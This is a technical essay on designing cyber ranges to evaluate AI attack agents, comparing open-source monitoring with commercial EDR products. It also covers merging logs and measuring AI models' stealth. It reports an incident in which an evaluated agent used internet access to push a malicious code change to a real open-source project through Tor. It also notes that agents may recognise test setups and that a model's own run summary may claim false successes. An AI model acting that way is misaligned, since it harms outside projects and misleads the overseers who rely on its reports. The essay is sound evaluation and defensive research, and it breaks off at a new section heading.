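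The case for commercial products holds even if open tools are better detectors. If a company's product misses most of an attack, a faithful range should miss it too. For instance, the commercial alerting system in AISI's staging environment flagged nothing, so a range with a better open tool would have misrepresented that environment.

A supporter of open tools could reply that an open range doesn't have to be passive. A builder could use Wazuh's active response or an AI defender, or imitate containment with a short script that disables an account when three serious alerts about it arrive from two different hosts within ten minutes. The attacker would lose its foothold in much the same way, and anyone could read the script's conditions.

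The script is enough to find out how a model behaves after losing an account, and it may be better for this purpose because the evaluator can trigger the loss at the same step in every run. But it can't show whether the model would have lost the account at a real company. For that, the conditions that trigger the loss have to match those in the vendor's product, which nobody outside the vendor can copy with confidence. The fidelity argument is therefore strongest for claims about whether and when a particular kind of company would stop an attack.

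### Which organisations run these products

The argument also depends on the organisations of interest running such products. As evidence, Prinos and Brush say that six market leaders (Microsoft, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro and Sophos) together hold 57.7% of the enterprise market. They cite a Microsoft post announcing that the research firm IDC had ranked the company first in "modern endpoint security" for 2024. Microsoft's share was 28.6%, about half of the combined 57.7% and up from 25.8% the year before.

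IDC's older reports show that its market shares are shares of revenue. IDC (2023) found that the six largest vendors took 55.2% of the money organisations spent on corporate endpoint security in 2022, up from 48.7% in 2021. The top six then included Trellix but not SentinelOne. In IDC's smaller category of modern endpoint security, CrowdStrike had 17.7% in 2022, Microsoft 16.4% and SentinelOne 2.8%. A builder who chose the market leader would have picked CrowdStrike on those figures and Microsoft two years later.

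Revenue share is a poor guide to how many organisations run a product. A bank with 100,000 computers might pay as much as a thousand small firms, and would count for as much in IDC's figures. A company that relies on Wazuh barely appears in those figures, because free tools bring in little or no revenue. The other 42.3% of the market is money that customers paid to other vendors, so it doesn't measure open-source use. The share of organisations with some commercial endpoint product could easily be well above 57.7%.

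Revenue figures also don't measure how customers have configured what they bought. The fidelity argument depends on the share of organisations whose product can respond autonomously and has permission to do so. A survey that asked organisations of different sizes and sectors which features they have turned on would be much better evidence than market share. Without one, any description of "the typical enterprise network" is a guess about both the brands in use and how they are configured.

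The answer probably differs a lot between kinds of organisation. Microsoft offers autonomous response to small firms as well as large ones. It introduced attack disruption for enterprise customers in November 2022 and later extended it to Defender for Business, according to its guide to that product. Small firms are also less likely to have a SOC, so automatic containment could be the only response to an overnight attack. A faithful range for such a firm might have a commercial product with default settings and nobody monitoring it. AISI's Zero Energy range came close to this.

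A large company is more likely to have analysts, a SIEM and years of exemptions for its own software. A range that installs the product with default settings and no SOC would lack both the analysts and any gaps those exemptions have created. CISA's criticism of an organisation that relied too heavily on host-based EDR also applies to ranges, because a commercial endpoint product doesn't replace the network monitoring that a well-run company would have alongside it.

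Laboratories are harder to represent. A research institute may have office laptops with a commercial sensor, a computing cluster that its staff run themselves, and instruments whose manufacturers don't allow extra software. Defender's preview feature for containing addresses helps a little, because protected laptops can block traffic from an instrument that has no sensor. It can't stop unprotected instruments from communicating with each other.

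For operators of power stations or water works, the fidelity argument may favour open tools. Many pump and switch controllers can't host an endpoint sensor, so operators often monitor network traffic instead. They may also keep the control network off the internet, which rules out a product that needs its vendor's cloud. A range for such an operator could reasonably have Defender on office computers and only Zeek and Suricata on the control network.

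### How a range changes the product

Even a well-chosen product may behave differently in a range. Prinos and Brush describe their lab as a controlled testbed and say it isn't a full copy of a company. It had eight hosts, seven with Windows and one with Linux, and only one was a workstation. Nobody used that workstation to read email or browse the web, so Prinos and Brush left out protections against malicious websites, which had nothing to act on. They also treated the "warn" setting as a block, since there was nobody to click through the warning.

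A test network with no users can make a crude rule look better than it is. It can also weaken detection by models that flag departures from an employee's habits, because there are no habits to compare against. Simulated staff can help with both problems if their behavior isn't so regular that any deviation stands out.

A new tenant also lacks the history of a real one. Microsoft advises watching a rule for 30 days before turning on blocking. Prinos and Brush ran their whole campaign of 20 attack runs in nine days. Their AI defenders had 26 policies to choose from, and in six of eight trials ended up with the same three. A company that had tuned the product for years would probably have many more policies in force, along with exemptions that a lab has no reason to create.

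A range can also give the product an unrealistic history of attacks. Evaluators normally reset the hosts after each run, but this doesn't reset the vendor's cloud. In Prinos and Brush's early trials, alerts from previous attacks accumulated in the tenant and raised the hosts' risk scores. Defender then contained accounts and isolated machines so quickly that several consecutive runs produced almost no results. Few real companies face a full-scale attack every day, so the trials made Defender look more aggressive than it would be in normal use.

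They dealt with this by resolving old alerts, releasing isolated machines and resetting risk scores between runs. They had to release contained users by hand because Microsoft offered no way to automate it. The cleanup made runs more comparable, but the autonomous layer's behaviour still drifted during the campaign, even when the configuration stayed the same. An evaluator who wants a realistic tenant would have to let it gather weeks of ordinary activity, then find a way to remove the traces of each attack without losing that activity.

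Prinos and Brush turned off Defender's cloud-delivered protection and automatic submission of suspicious files because Microsoft can change its detection intelligence during an experiment. The sensors still sent telemetry to Microsoft, however, and the autonomous layer still contained users. Their results therefore apply to a version of Defender somewhere between an isolated sensor and the full service.

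Because these differences point in opposite directions, an evaluator can't apply a simple correction, such as assuming that a real company would detect 20% more. A weaker form of Prinos and Brush's argument still holds. A range with Defender contains a kind of response that a range with Wazuh alone doesn't, but the timing and frequency of that response may differ from those in a real company. Evaluators could measure the error by running the same attack tool on a range and on the networks of several willing companies that use the same product. NodeZero's customers already use it for authorised tests on their own networks, so such a comparison looks feasible.

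### Cloud products on a restricted network

People who build test networks may soon have less freedom to leave endpoint products connected to a vendor's cloud. AISI had given AI agents internet access during an evaluation because real attackers have it. On 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub.

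AISI stopped the related evaluations and later paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announced that most evaluation activity could resume. The institute had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring of runs, and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

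These restrictions respond to what AI agents did with their own internet access. A sensor's connection to its vendor is a separate route, so a builder could block the agents' access and still allow the sensor's connection, much as Palmer and Chen did on their Elastic range. A cloud-dependent product could remain usable under strict rules if the organisation running the tests accepts this exception.

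That exception is harder to justify when the attacker is a capable AI agent. The sensor runs on the hosts the agent is trying to control, and those hosts are allowed to contact an outside service. The builder would need to make sure the route carries only sensor traffic, for example by sending it through a checkpoint that is outside the range and that the agent can't reach. Each additional product adds its own list of addresses, which the vendor may change.

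Telemetry from a test can also be sensitive. If a range automatically submits suspicious files to the vendor, they may include attack code written by an unreleased model. The vendor could use this code to improve its product, which would benefit its customers. But the model's developer may not have agreed to share the code, and the next model tested on the range would face a product already improved using the previous model's attacks.

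An evaluator who can't permit any outside connection could still install a commercial sensor and use the protections that work on the host alone. SentinelOne would probably lose less than Defender, because it does more of its analysis on the host. Defender would lose the correlation across hosts, accounts and email that attack disruption depends on. Microsoft says attack disruption can work for customers who have only Defender for Endpoint, but this doesn't mean it works without the cloud. A disconnected Defender range would be a reasonable model of an isolated control network with some Windows computers, but a poor model of an ordinary office.

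## The case for running both

A range can run open sensors and a commercial product side by side. The product supplies the alerts and blocks that an attacker would face at a company that uses it. The open sensors keep a record that the evaluator can search, rescore and share.

Running both also makes comparisons fairer. An AI agent rarely takes the same route twice, so if it triggers more alerts in a Wazuh run than in a Defender run, the route may explain the difference. When both tools monitor the same run, the attack is the same for both. The comparison is fair only until the commercial product first blocks something, since a block can end the run for both tools.

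In this design, the evaluator still can't see the product's detection logic, but she can check its output. When the product raises no alert, she can find out whether the attack step happened and what traces it left.

*ATLASv2* (Riddle, Westfall and Bates, 2024) used this arrangement on a small scale with human attackers. The team ran Carbon Black Cloud, VMware's commercial EDR product, alongside Sysmon on two Windows 7 machines, and also collected Windows audit logs, Firefox logs and name lookups. Two researchers used the machines as their main workstations for four days, with video meetings, email and office documents. On the fifth day, the team ran ten attacks during ordinary work. The 154 GB public release includes the Carbon Black events, so anyone can compare them with Sysmon's without buying a licence. The paper treats Carbon Black as one more source of events and doesn't discuss what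 it blocked, so it is a precedent only for the recording half of the design.

Attack Range, a tool from the SIEM vendor Splunk for building small monitored networks, now automates some of the installation work. Splunk's *Introducing Attack Range v3.0* describes how the tool can install CrowdStrike's Falcon or Carbon Black Cloud on a Windows server and bring the product's logs into the range's central store, if the user has a subscription. That store is a commercial product too, so an evaluator who wants to share the record should also keep the raw log files.

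### Building one timeline

The evaluator starts with the independent logs, which come from Zeek for the network and from Sysmon and standard Windows logging for the hosts. Each host should forward its logs immediately to a server the attacker can't reach, because intruders often delete local copies. The open sensors should only record, because if they also blocked activity, it would be harder to tell which tool had stopped the attacker.

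Before resetting the range, the evaluator exports the commercial product's alerts and automatic actions, along with as much telemetry as the contract allows, and saves the product's settings and version numbers. Exports can be late or incomplete, so Prinos and Brush also collected firewall and application-control events directly from each Windows host.

The attacker's action log lists what the attacker tried, on which machine, when, and with what result. For an AI agent, the software that passes its commands to the range can write this log automatically. The log should include the output of each command, because a model's summary of its own run may include successes that never happened. Without this log, nobody knows how many steps the attack had, so nobody can calculate a detection rate.

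Times recorded by hand are less reliable. The timetable that Riddle and colleagues published lists one attack as starting at 15:36, half an hour after its time window ends at 15:05. Anyone matching logs to that entry has to guess which time is wrong.

The clocks have to agree before anyone can merge these records. Every machine should take its time from the same server and record its logs in UTC. By default, Windows domain logins work with clocks up to five minutes apart, so a network can run normally while its log timestamps are minutes out. A virtual machine restored from a snapshot may also start with an old time.

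The evaluator can expose such errors by launching a harmless program with a unique name on every host at the start and end of each run. If the action log has the launch at 10:00:00 and a host's log has it at 10:00:04, she subtracts four seconds from that host's entries. If the gap is different at the end of the run, the clock drifted.

She then puts all the entries in one table, ordered by corrected time, and links each attacker action to the entries it probably caused. Prinos and Brush wrote a program that looked for Defender events on the same host within a time window, allowing for late reporting and clock drift.

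The width of the window affects how many unrelated alerts match an attack step by chance. Suppose a product raises 12 unrelated alerts an hour on a busy server, at random times. A window of five minutes on either side of an attack step will contain two of them on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is about 86% (1 − e⁻²). With 30 seconds on either side, the chance drops to about 18%, but the window will also miss alerts that arrive late. A match should therefore also require a shared detail, such as the same account, program or destination address. The evaluator should keep entries that match nothing, since they may be false alarms or signs of a missing log.

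### When the records differ

Suppose an AI agent attacks a small office network that runs Zeek, Sysmon and a commercial EDR product. These are five steps from the invented attack.

| Attack step | Attacker's log | Independent logs | Product's export | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks for shared folders on nearby machines | Succeeded | Zeek has 40 connections | Nothing | The product didn't record the step, or didn't export it |
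| 2. Logs in to the file server with a stolen password | Succeeded | Windows has the login | Login in the telemetry, no alert | Recorded but not alerted |
| 3. Starts a program on the file server | Failed, "access denied" | No program start | Nothing | An unreported block, or ordinary file permissions |
| 4. Lists the network's user accounts | Succeeded | Zeek has the query from the workstation | Blocked "credential theft" on the workstation by a Windows system process | A false alarm at the same moment |
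| 5. Copies files to a second server | Succeeded | Sysmon has the copying program, Zeek has nothing | Alert with both servers' names | A gap in Zeek's record |

An evaluator with only the product's export might report alerts on two of the five steps, including one block. The merged table supports one detection, at step 5. Steps 1 and 2 raised no alert. A better rule could help at step 2, but it is unclear whether one could help at step 1.

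At step 3, the attacker's log is the only sign of a possible block. Prinos and Brush had two such cases among 15 prevented actions. The evaluator can check the Windows logs for a permission error, or repeat the step on a copy of the server without the product installed. If the step fails there too, the product probably wasn't responsible.

Time alone is a poor basis for a match. In step 4, the product blocked a routine Windows process while the attacker was doing something else on the same machine. Prinos and Brush found that one of Defender's credential-theft rules fired mostly on processes of this kind.

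Independent logs can fail too, as in step 5. *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026), a dataset of about 870 sessions, had isolated losses in its packet captures, while the host and browser logs for the same sessions stayed intact. A range with only one independent log would have had nothing to fill that gap. Because of such losses, an evaluator also shouldn't assume that the open record is right whenever it conflicts with the product.

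### Two tools on one host

Sensors that only record rarely interfere with an EDR product. Riddle and colleagues ran Sysmon and Carbon Black on the same machines and reported no conflict. Conflicts are more likely when two products scan and block files, because each may delay or quarantine files the other is trying to read. This could happen if a builder adds Elastic Defend in blocking mode to a host that already has Microsoft Defender.

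To avoid such conflicts, Defender's antivirus component has a passive mode. In this mode it still scans files and raises detections but doesn't block anything, according to Prelude Security's vendor guide *Microsoft Defender Passive Mode*. Passive mode is available only on hosts enrolled in Defender for Endpoint.

On enrolled workstations, Defender normally switches to passive mode automatically when someone installs another antivirus product. It doesn't switch automatically on Windows Server, where Microsoft tells administrators to set the mode themselves. A range with both kinds of machine can therefore end up with Defender passive on the workstations and active on the servers, even though nobody chose that setup.

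In 2023 Microsoft ranked Defender's active mode as the best protection, followed by passive mode with "EDR in block mode" and then passive mode alone. Block mode lets the EDR component act on threats that the main antivirus missed. An evaluator who installs a second antivirus product may be testing Defender in the mode Microsoft ranked third, while her report gives the result simply as Defender's. A single Microsoft command shows whether a host is in normal, passive or EDR block mode, so she can save its output for every host before each run.

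Trend Micro's *Coexistence of Deep Security Agent with Microsoft Defender Antivirus* warns that Defender's tamper protection, which blocks changes to its settings, can prevent Defender from switching to passive mode. It suggests keeping the antimalware component of only one product. A Trend Micro compatibility page lists only one Defender version that the company has tested with its own product. Microsoft updates Defender often, so a supported pair of versions may not last through a long series of runs. The safest arrangement is probably one blocking product per host, with open-source sensors that only record.

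Even passive sensors change what an attacker sees on the host. An AI agent that lists the running programs will find Sysmon and Wazuh next to the commercial product. It may then act more cautiously than it would on an ordinary office computer, or conclude that it is in a test.

The test range also leaves traces in the logs. Riddle and colleagues ran each attack on a different snapshot, so every attack log begins with similar startup activity. They warn researchers building anomaly detectors to account for this, since a detector could learn to recognise the startup instead of the attack.

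Builders can reduce the footprint by collecting traffic outside the hosts and using the log forwarding built into Windows. They can also measure the remaining effect by running the same AI agent several times with the extra sensors and several times without. If the agent gets equally far and triggers similar product alerts in both sets of runs, the sensors probably aren't distorting the result much.

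### Freezing a product's output

An evaluator can also let others study a commercial product's output without running the product. In *SecRespond*, released in July 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues did this for a test of AI incident responders. They attacked ten cloud hosts, eight running Linux and two running Windows, and then took a snapshot of each disk. The model under test gets the read-only snapshot and a security product's alerts, vulnerability findings and configuration checks, and must reconstruct the attack and plan the clean-up.

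The paper calls the software only a "host security product", but it is almost certainly Alibaba Cloud Security Center. The instructions to the models label the product's files "SAS", which is also Alibaba Cloud's abbreviation for Security Center in its command-line tool. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, and they link to the documentation for its disk scanner.

The disks hold much more evidence than the alerts. In one scenario, the attacker enters through an unprotected database, and the product's two alerts cover only a remote shell and its outbound connection. The model has to search the disk to find the attacker's login key, scheduled job and startup script. Experts wrote a checklist for each host, with 280 items in total, to replace the attacker's action log.

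Wang and colleagues designed the attacks so that 30–40% of the actions could trigger alerts. They chose that share to test whether models would look beyond the alerts, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much Security Center detects in practice.

None of the 23 models found and fixed everything on any host. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest overall, with 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for planning repairs, although it refused one of the ten scenarios. Models usually found what the alerts pointed to but often missed changes that triggered no alerts. If real analysts work the same way, an attack that triggers a few alerts may still leave most of its changes in place after the clean-up.

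The researchers also scanned the disks with a commercial product that inspects disk images without running on the host. It scored 43.6% on malicious files and other direct signs of intrusion, but only 2.1% on the changes that let an attacker survive a restart or clean-up. Evaluators can therefore try new tools on an old attack if those tools work on stored files, but not if they have to monitor programs as they run.

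The public package contains the disk archives, the product's findings, the checklists, and the instructions for models and graders. Its licence permits non-commercial use and adaptation, with credit and under the same terms. The package includes no attack scripts, so another laboratory would have to rebuild them to repeat the attacks against a different EDR product.

It is also unclear how closely the alert files match the product's original output. The paper describes downloading them from the security platform after each attack, but the *SecRespond* dataset card labels them synthetic, and their folders are named "sas-mock". The paper applies "synthetic" to all the released evidence, so the word may mean only that the attacks were staged. Someone studying Security Center itself would need to know whether anyone had rewritten the alerts.

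A frozen disk, like any stored run, can't show how a live attacker would react to a block. Evaluators could publish the attacker's log from a live run with blocking switched on, so readers could study how that model responded. Learning how the next model responds would require another live run against the product.

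## Whether the two kinds of tool detect the same attacks

Running only an open stack saves work, but whether it can stand in for a commercial product depends on what evaluators want to claim. To rank AI models by stealth, they only need the open stack to put the models in the same order as the product would. To claim that a model evades enterprise defences, they also need the detection rates to match. If the open stack misses 80% of the model's attack steps, the product has to miss about 80% too.

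### When the order holds and when it flips

Suppose three AI models each attack the same network in ten steps, and an evaluator calculates the average number of steps that raise an alert over many runs.

| Alerts per ten steps | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open stack | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Commercial product | 9 | 7 | 5 |

C is the stealthiest model by both tools' results, so an evaluator with only the open stack would publish the right ranking. She would be wrong to add that C gets 80% of its steps past a company's defences, because the commercial product raises alerts on half of them. In this example the product detects three more steps than the open stack for every model, so she could measure the gap once, with model A, and add three to her other results, but the gap between real tools may not be constant.

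The two tools can rank models differently when the models take different routes. Suppose the open stack raises alerts on 50% of the steps that leave traces mostly in network traffic and 10% of those that leave traces mostly on hosts, while the commercial product raises alerts on 10% of the network steps and 50% of the host steps.

| | Network steps | Host steps | Open stack's alerts | Product's alerts |
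|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model C | 2 | 8 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Model C appears the stealthiest of the three models when measured with the open stack and the least stealthy when measured with the product, although neither tool has malfunctioned. Each tool raises alerts on an average of three steps in ten across the three models, so an evaluator who checked only the overall rates would think the tools were interchangeable.

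The arithmetic behind the table also shows when a ranking of models will hold for either kind of tool. If a model takes n₁ network steps and n₂ host steps, and a tool raises alerts on shares p₁ and p₂ of them, the expected number of alerts is n₁p₁ + n₂p₂. A model that takes more steps of both kinds than another is expected to trigger more alerts, whatever the shares are. The order can flip only if one model takes more network steps and the other more host steps. An open stack is more likely to rank two versions of the same model correctly than two models from different developers, because the versions probably attack in similar ways. But the formula treats each step separately, so it doesn't apply to products that combine several weak signals into one alert.

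### Rules on paper

The easiest way to compare tools is to count the ATT&CK techniques their rules cover. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) did this for four rule sets as they stood in October 2022, when ATT&CK listed 191 techniques. They then repeated the count using only the rules that each set's writers had rated high or critical.

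| Rule set | Rules | Techniques with at least one rule | With high-rated rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | 46% |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 79% | 62% |

The last column is only a rough comparison because the rule writers rated different things. Splunk and Elastic scored risk, Carbon Black rated severity, and Sigma rated how urgently an analyst should respond.

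Virkud and colleagues call the first three rule sets commercial, but Splunk and Elastic publish theirs. Only Carbon Black's rules required a licence, and customers could read them. The study therefore can't show how an open stack compares with the closed models inside a commercial product.

Virkud and colleagues ranked the techniques in each rule set by the share of rules devoted to them, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between Sigma and Carbon Black was 0.793, higher than Carbon Black's correlation with Splunk (0.634) or Elastic (0.744). Volunteers writing Sigma rules had much the same priorities as the vendors, even though Sigma covered far more techniques.

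The similar ranking of techniques is weak support for using open rules to rank AI models, because it shows where rule writers put their effort, not which attacks would set off the rules. Sigma's higher coverage is also weak evidence that it detects more attacks, because a technique counts as covered whether its rules catch one way of carrying it out or fifty. A risk-assessment company told the researchers that some of its customers nevertheless read 90% coverage as "90% secure".

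Tools can also agree because they miss the same attacks. None of the three vendors had a rule for 53 of the techniques. For 21 of these, the researchers found that the suggested detection methods don't work well, often because they would produce too many false alarms. Another 13 target systems other than ordinary hosts, such as cloud servers. If an AI model uses mostly techniques like these, an open stack and a commercial product may both miss it, and the open stack's result would then correctly show how much the commercial product detects.

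The labels are a poor basis for comparison. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular malware families and software flaws, that at least two of the three vendors mentioned in their rules. For 19 of these threats, no two vendors shared a technique label. Across all 37, the vendors agreed on 12.5% of the labels.

Some of this disagreement is over how to label the same events. Splunk and Elastic each had a rule for unusual uses of a Windows program that looks up domain names, and the two rules differed by only one option. Splunk labelled the activity as data theft, while Elastic labelled it as an attacker's communication with a compromised machine. An evaluator who compared the tools' alerts by label would record two different detections. She could also mistake two rules with the same label for equivalents, though they may match quite different actions. Linking each alert to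 an entry in the attacker's action log avoids both problems.

### What each tool records

A tool can detect only attacks that leave traces in its telemetry, and the EDR Telemetry Project compares the telemetry that different tools collect. According to its public repository, tsale's *EDR Telemetry*, the project covers commercial EDR products and separate sensors like Sysmon. Its contributors perform controlled actions on a host and note which ones appear in the raw telemetry.

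A range builder could use the comparison to predict where two tools will disagree. If Sysmon records a type of event and a product doesn't, an open rule based on that event may raise an alert that the product's customers wouldn't see. The prediction holds only for the configuration the project tested. Prinos and Brush note that all its tests use default settings, so it doesn't measure the effect of tuning a product's policies. The comparison also leaves out add-on modules. According to the project's description, as reprinted by Kali Linux Tutorials, Elastic offers additional telemetry in free or paid modules, so a range that uses them may record more than the comparison shows.

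The same description warns that the table doesn't represent a product's ability to detect or prevent a threat. Many readers seem to have ignored this. Magonia's *Why the EDR Telemetry Project is Misleading* calls the project's intention noble but argues that its scores indicate little about detection. Magonia's follow-up, *EDR Telemetry Project from Misleading to Actively Deceptive* (2026), collects comments from Reddit users who treated the scores as a ranking of products. One person who asked whether to choose Defender or SentinelOne was referred to the table.

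### From telemetry to alerts

Product tests by MITRE show how far recording and alerting can diverge. In each round, MITRE imitated one or two known attacker groups on a network protected by a vendor's product. It ran the attack without interruption and noted whether the product recorded each step and whether it raised an alert. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed the four rounds from 2018 to 2022, in which 37 vendors took part.

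Each product received two scores. Visibility is the share of all steps that the product recorded. Analytic coverage is the share of recorded steps on which it also raised an alert. Multiplying the two gives the share of all steps that led to an alert. For the 2020 round, which had 174 steps, two well-known products compare as follows.

| Product | Steps recorded | Recorded steps with an alert | All steps with an alert |
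|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 87.4% | 46.2% | 40% |
| FireEye | 78.2% | 90.3% | 71% |

CrowdStrike recorded more of the attack, but FireEye raised many more alerts. Elsewhere, Shen and colleagues write that CrowdStrike raised no alarm on 88 of the 152 steps it recorded, which would make its second score, the share of recorded steps that raised an alarm, 42%. FireEye is well ahead on alerts with either figure. CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection coverage in this round, based on the 20 main steps into which MITRE had grouped the 174 smaller ones.

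CrowdStrike's and FireEye's products are both commercial, but one raised alerts on nearly twice as many steps as the other. An evaluator who measured a model's stealth against CrowdStrike in 2020 couldn't have assumed the model would be equally stealthy against FireEye. Enterprise defences therefore have no single level of detection that an open stack could match.

Even with the same alerts, the choice of score can change which tool looks better. MITRE's alerts vary in detail: the most useful ones identify the attacker's technique, less specific ones identify only the tactic (the attacker's immediate aim), and general ones merely call the activity malicious. Shen and colleagues combine these into a confidence score:

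C = (4 × technique alerts + 3 × tactic alerts + 2 × general alerts + steps only recorded) ÷ (4 × all recorded steps)

Suppose two products each record 100 steps. The first identifies the technique on 50 steps and raises no alert on the rest, so it scores (200 + 50) ÷ 400, or 62.5%. The second raises a general alert on all 100 steps and scores 200 ÷ 400, or 50%. The first product scores higher despite raising half as many alerts. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weights by intuition. Different weights could reverse the result, so evaluators should decide how to score the products before the test.

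Coverage figures from older rounds also go out of date. Average analytic coverage rose from 69.8% in the 2020 round to 85.5% in the 2022 round. Some of this rise may be due to the different attacks used, because detection of a technique depends heavily on how the attacker carries it out. One file-collection technique was recorded by every product in 2020 but by only one of 30 in 2022, when it was carried out differently. A tool's result on one version of a technique is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

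The tests also suggest that open and commercial tools might differ most in recording some kinds of network communication. In the 2020 round, only about 40% of the products recorded two such kinds, although more than 80% recorded other communication techniques that set up ordinary connections. Zeek and Suricata can record at least the outline of those two kinds if the traffic reaches their sensors. A network-heavy attacker might therefore be easier to detect in a range that relies on these tools than it would have been at many companies. The second invented example above describes this situation, though the 2020 figures can't show whether it applies to current products.

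### From alerts to blocks

MITRE's later rounds included protection tests, where products could stop the attack. In the 2022 round, 22 vendors took part in eight Windows tests, and 17 of them also took part in a Linux test. Between 53% and 95% of the products stopped the attack, depending on the test. In one scenario, 19 of the 22 products had blocked the attack by the point where Shen and colleagues thought its hostile purpose was obvious. The other three had recorded a connected series of steps by then, but acted later or not at all.

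The way MITRE divided the attacks may have affected these results. For four of the protection tests, MITRE took steps from one continuous attack in the detection test and ran them separately. In three of the four, only 55–73% of products blocked the attack. Shen and colleagues conclude that isolated steps gave the products too little evidence to act on. A comparison built from isolated steps would therefore tend to overrate open stacks, whose rules mostly match single events, and underrate products that combine evidence over a whole attack.

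In an older experiment, *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats*, Karantzas and Patsakis (2021) ran the same attacks against Elastic and closed products. They tried four ways of getting malicious code to run on an employee's computer. Their text mentions eleven products, but their results cover 28, which fits their total of 112 attacks at four per product. More than half of the attacks succeeded, and most of those raised no alert.

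| Product | Attacks stopped, of four |
|---|---|
| Elastic EDR | 2 |
| Comodo OpenEDR (public source code) | 2 |
| CrowdStrike Falcon | 1 |
| Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, first test | 2 |
| Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, after an update | 3 |
| SentinelOne, first test | 1 |
| SentinelOne, newer version | 4 |
| FortiEDR | 4 |

Elastic and OpenEDR scored in the middle of the range, so these results provide no evidence that products with public code or rules were generally worse. They don't show that such products were equal either, because with only four attacks, one more success or failure changes a product's score by 25 percentage points. SentinelOne's improvement between versions was larger than the differences between most products.

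The set-ups weren't equal, because Karantzas and Patsakis turned on nearly every protection in some products and kept the defaults in others, and several vendors helped configure their own. Elastic EDR also includes Elastic's closed endpoint component, so its score doesn't apply to a range that runs only the public rules. The researchers left measuring false alarms for future work. Vendors have had five years to change their products since the experiment.

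### Recent tests that include Elastic

For its *Detailed EDR_XDR Solutions Overview* (2026), the Polish testing laboratory AVLab examined Elastic Defend between March and June 2026, using the same method and grades that it applies to other vendors' products. The test network had two Windows workstations and a domain controller.

In the first phase, AVLab set the product to detect without blocking and ran scripted attack steps with Caldera, MITRE's free attack-simulation software. Elastic earned the top grade for visibility on a single host at every stage, from the first infected attachment to the theft of data. Connecting events across hosts was harder and sometimes required an analyst to check the links. The second phase used default settings and eight of AVLab's own attacks. In two of them, a language model chose the attacker's next actions, so the test is closer to an AI evaluation than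 the older studies were. Overall, Elastic qualified for the higher of AVLab's two certification levels, although some records lacked part of the command line.

This is good evidence that Elastic Defend records most of what an investigator would need. It is weaker evidence on whether an open stack can replace a closed product, because AVLab, too, tested Elastic with its closed endpoint component. The grades are also too coarse to compare levels of detection, because two products could both have full visibility of an attack but raise alerts on quite different steps. None of the five questions AVLab set out to answer concerns false alarms.

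AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) required products to show most stages of an attack, give investigators enough context, and keep alerts manageable. Nine products passed, including Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR and Fortinet's FortiEDR, but none is an open-source stack. Because passing only means meeting a minimum standard, the certification doesn't show which certified products are harder to evade.

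### What a sound comparison would need

None of these studies compared Wazuh, Suricata or Sigma rules with a closed EDR product on the same attacks. Adding the open tools to MITRE's results afterwards would also be difficult. Shen and colleagues point out that MITRE publishes what each product detected but not the underlying system logs and network events, which the open rules need as input.

The ATLASv2 recordings by Riddle and colleagues include Sysmon and Carbon Black data from the same machines, so they would be an easy place to start. Researchers could run Sigma rules over the Sysmon data, count the attack steps detected and the false alarms, and check whether Carbon Black recorded the same steps. Because the machines ran Windows 7, this would test the method more than it would show how current products perform.

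A proper test would run both tools on the same hosts during the same attacks, with blocking off, and compare them step by step. Overall detection rates don't show whether the tools detect the same steps. If an attack has 100 steps and each tool raises alerts on 50, they may have detected the same 50 or completely different ones. The evaluator should report how many steps both tools detected, how many only one did, and how many neither did.

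The comparison should also count false alarms. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of network alerts at real SOCs, where analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and only 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. A few days of simulated office work before the attacks would show how many false alarms each tool raises.

A fair comparison of detection rates holds the number of false alarms constant. Suppose an open stack detects 70% of attack steps but raises 200 false alarms a day, while a product detects 50% and raises 10. If the evaluator turns off the open stack's noisiest rules until only 10 false alarms a day remain, it might detect just 30%, less than the product. She has to do this tuning on ordinary activity alone, before anyone sees the attacks, or she may keep the rules that happen to catch them.

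An evaluator needs more than a few AI models to test whether the open stack ranks them in the same order as the commercial product. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated tools would agree one time in six by luck. With five models, the chance falls to 1 in 120. Models from several developers would make the test harder, because they're more likely to attack in different ways. Each model also needs enough runs to distinguish it from models with similar alert rates. If one model triggers alerts in 10 of 20 runs and another in 8 of 20, the difference could easily be chance, so a tool that reverses them isn't necessarily wrong.

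Measuring blocking requires a separate series of runs with the product's protections on. The evaluator can't pair these runs step by step with the earlier ones, but she can compare how often the attack reached its goal and how far it got before the first block.

Testing a second commercial product would make the results much easier to interpret. Shen and colleagues and Karantzas and Patsakis both found large differences among commercial products, so an open stack's detections will probably differ somewhat from those of any one product. If they differ from CrowdStrike's about as often as Defender's do, the open stack is a reasonable substitute for an unspecified commercial product. If they differ much more often, evaluators who want to make claims about companies will need to run the commercial product itself.

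## AI attack runs under open-source monitoring

In 2026 several research groups published runs in which AI agents attacked networks monitored with open-source tools. Most measured how long a defender took to notice the attack. That delay depends on the tools, whoever reads their output, and the network, so isolating the tools' effect takes some work.

### Twenty attacks on two networks

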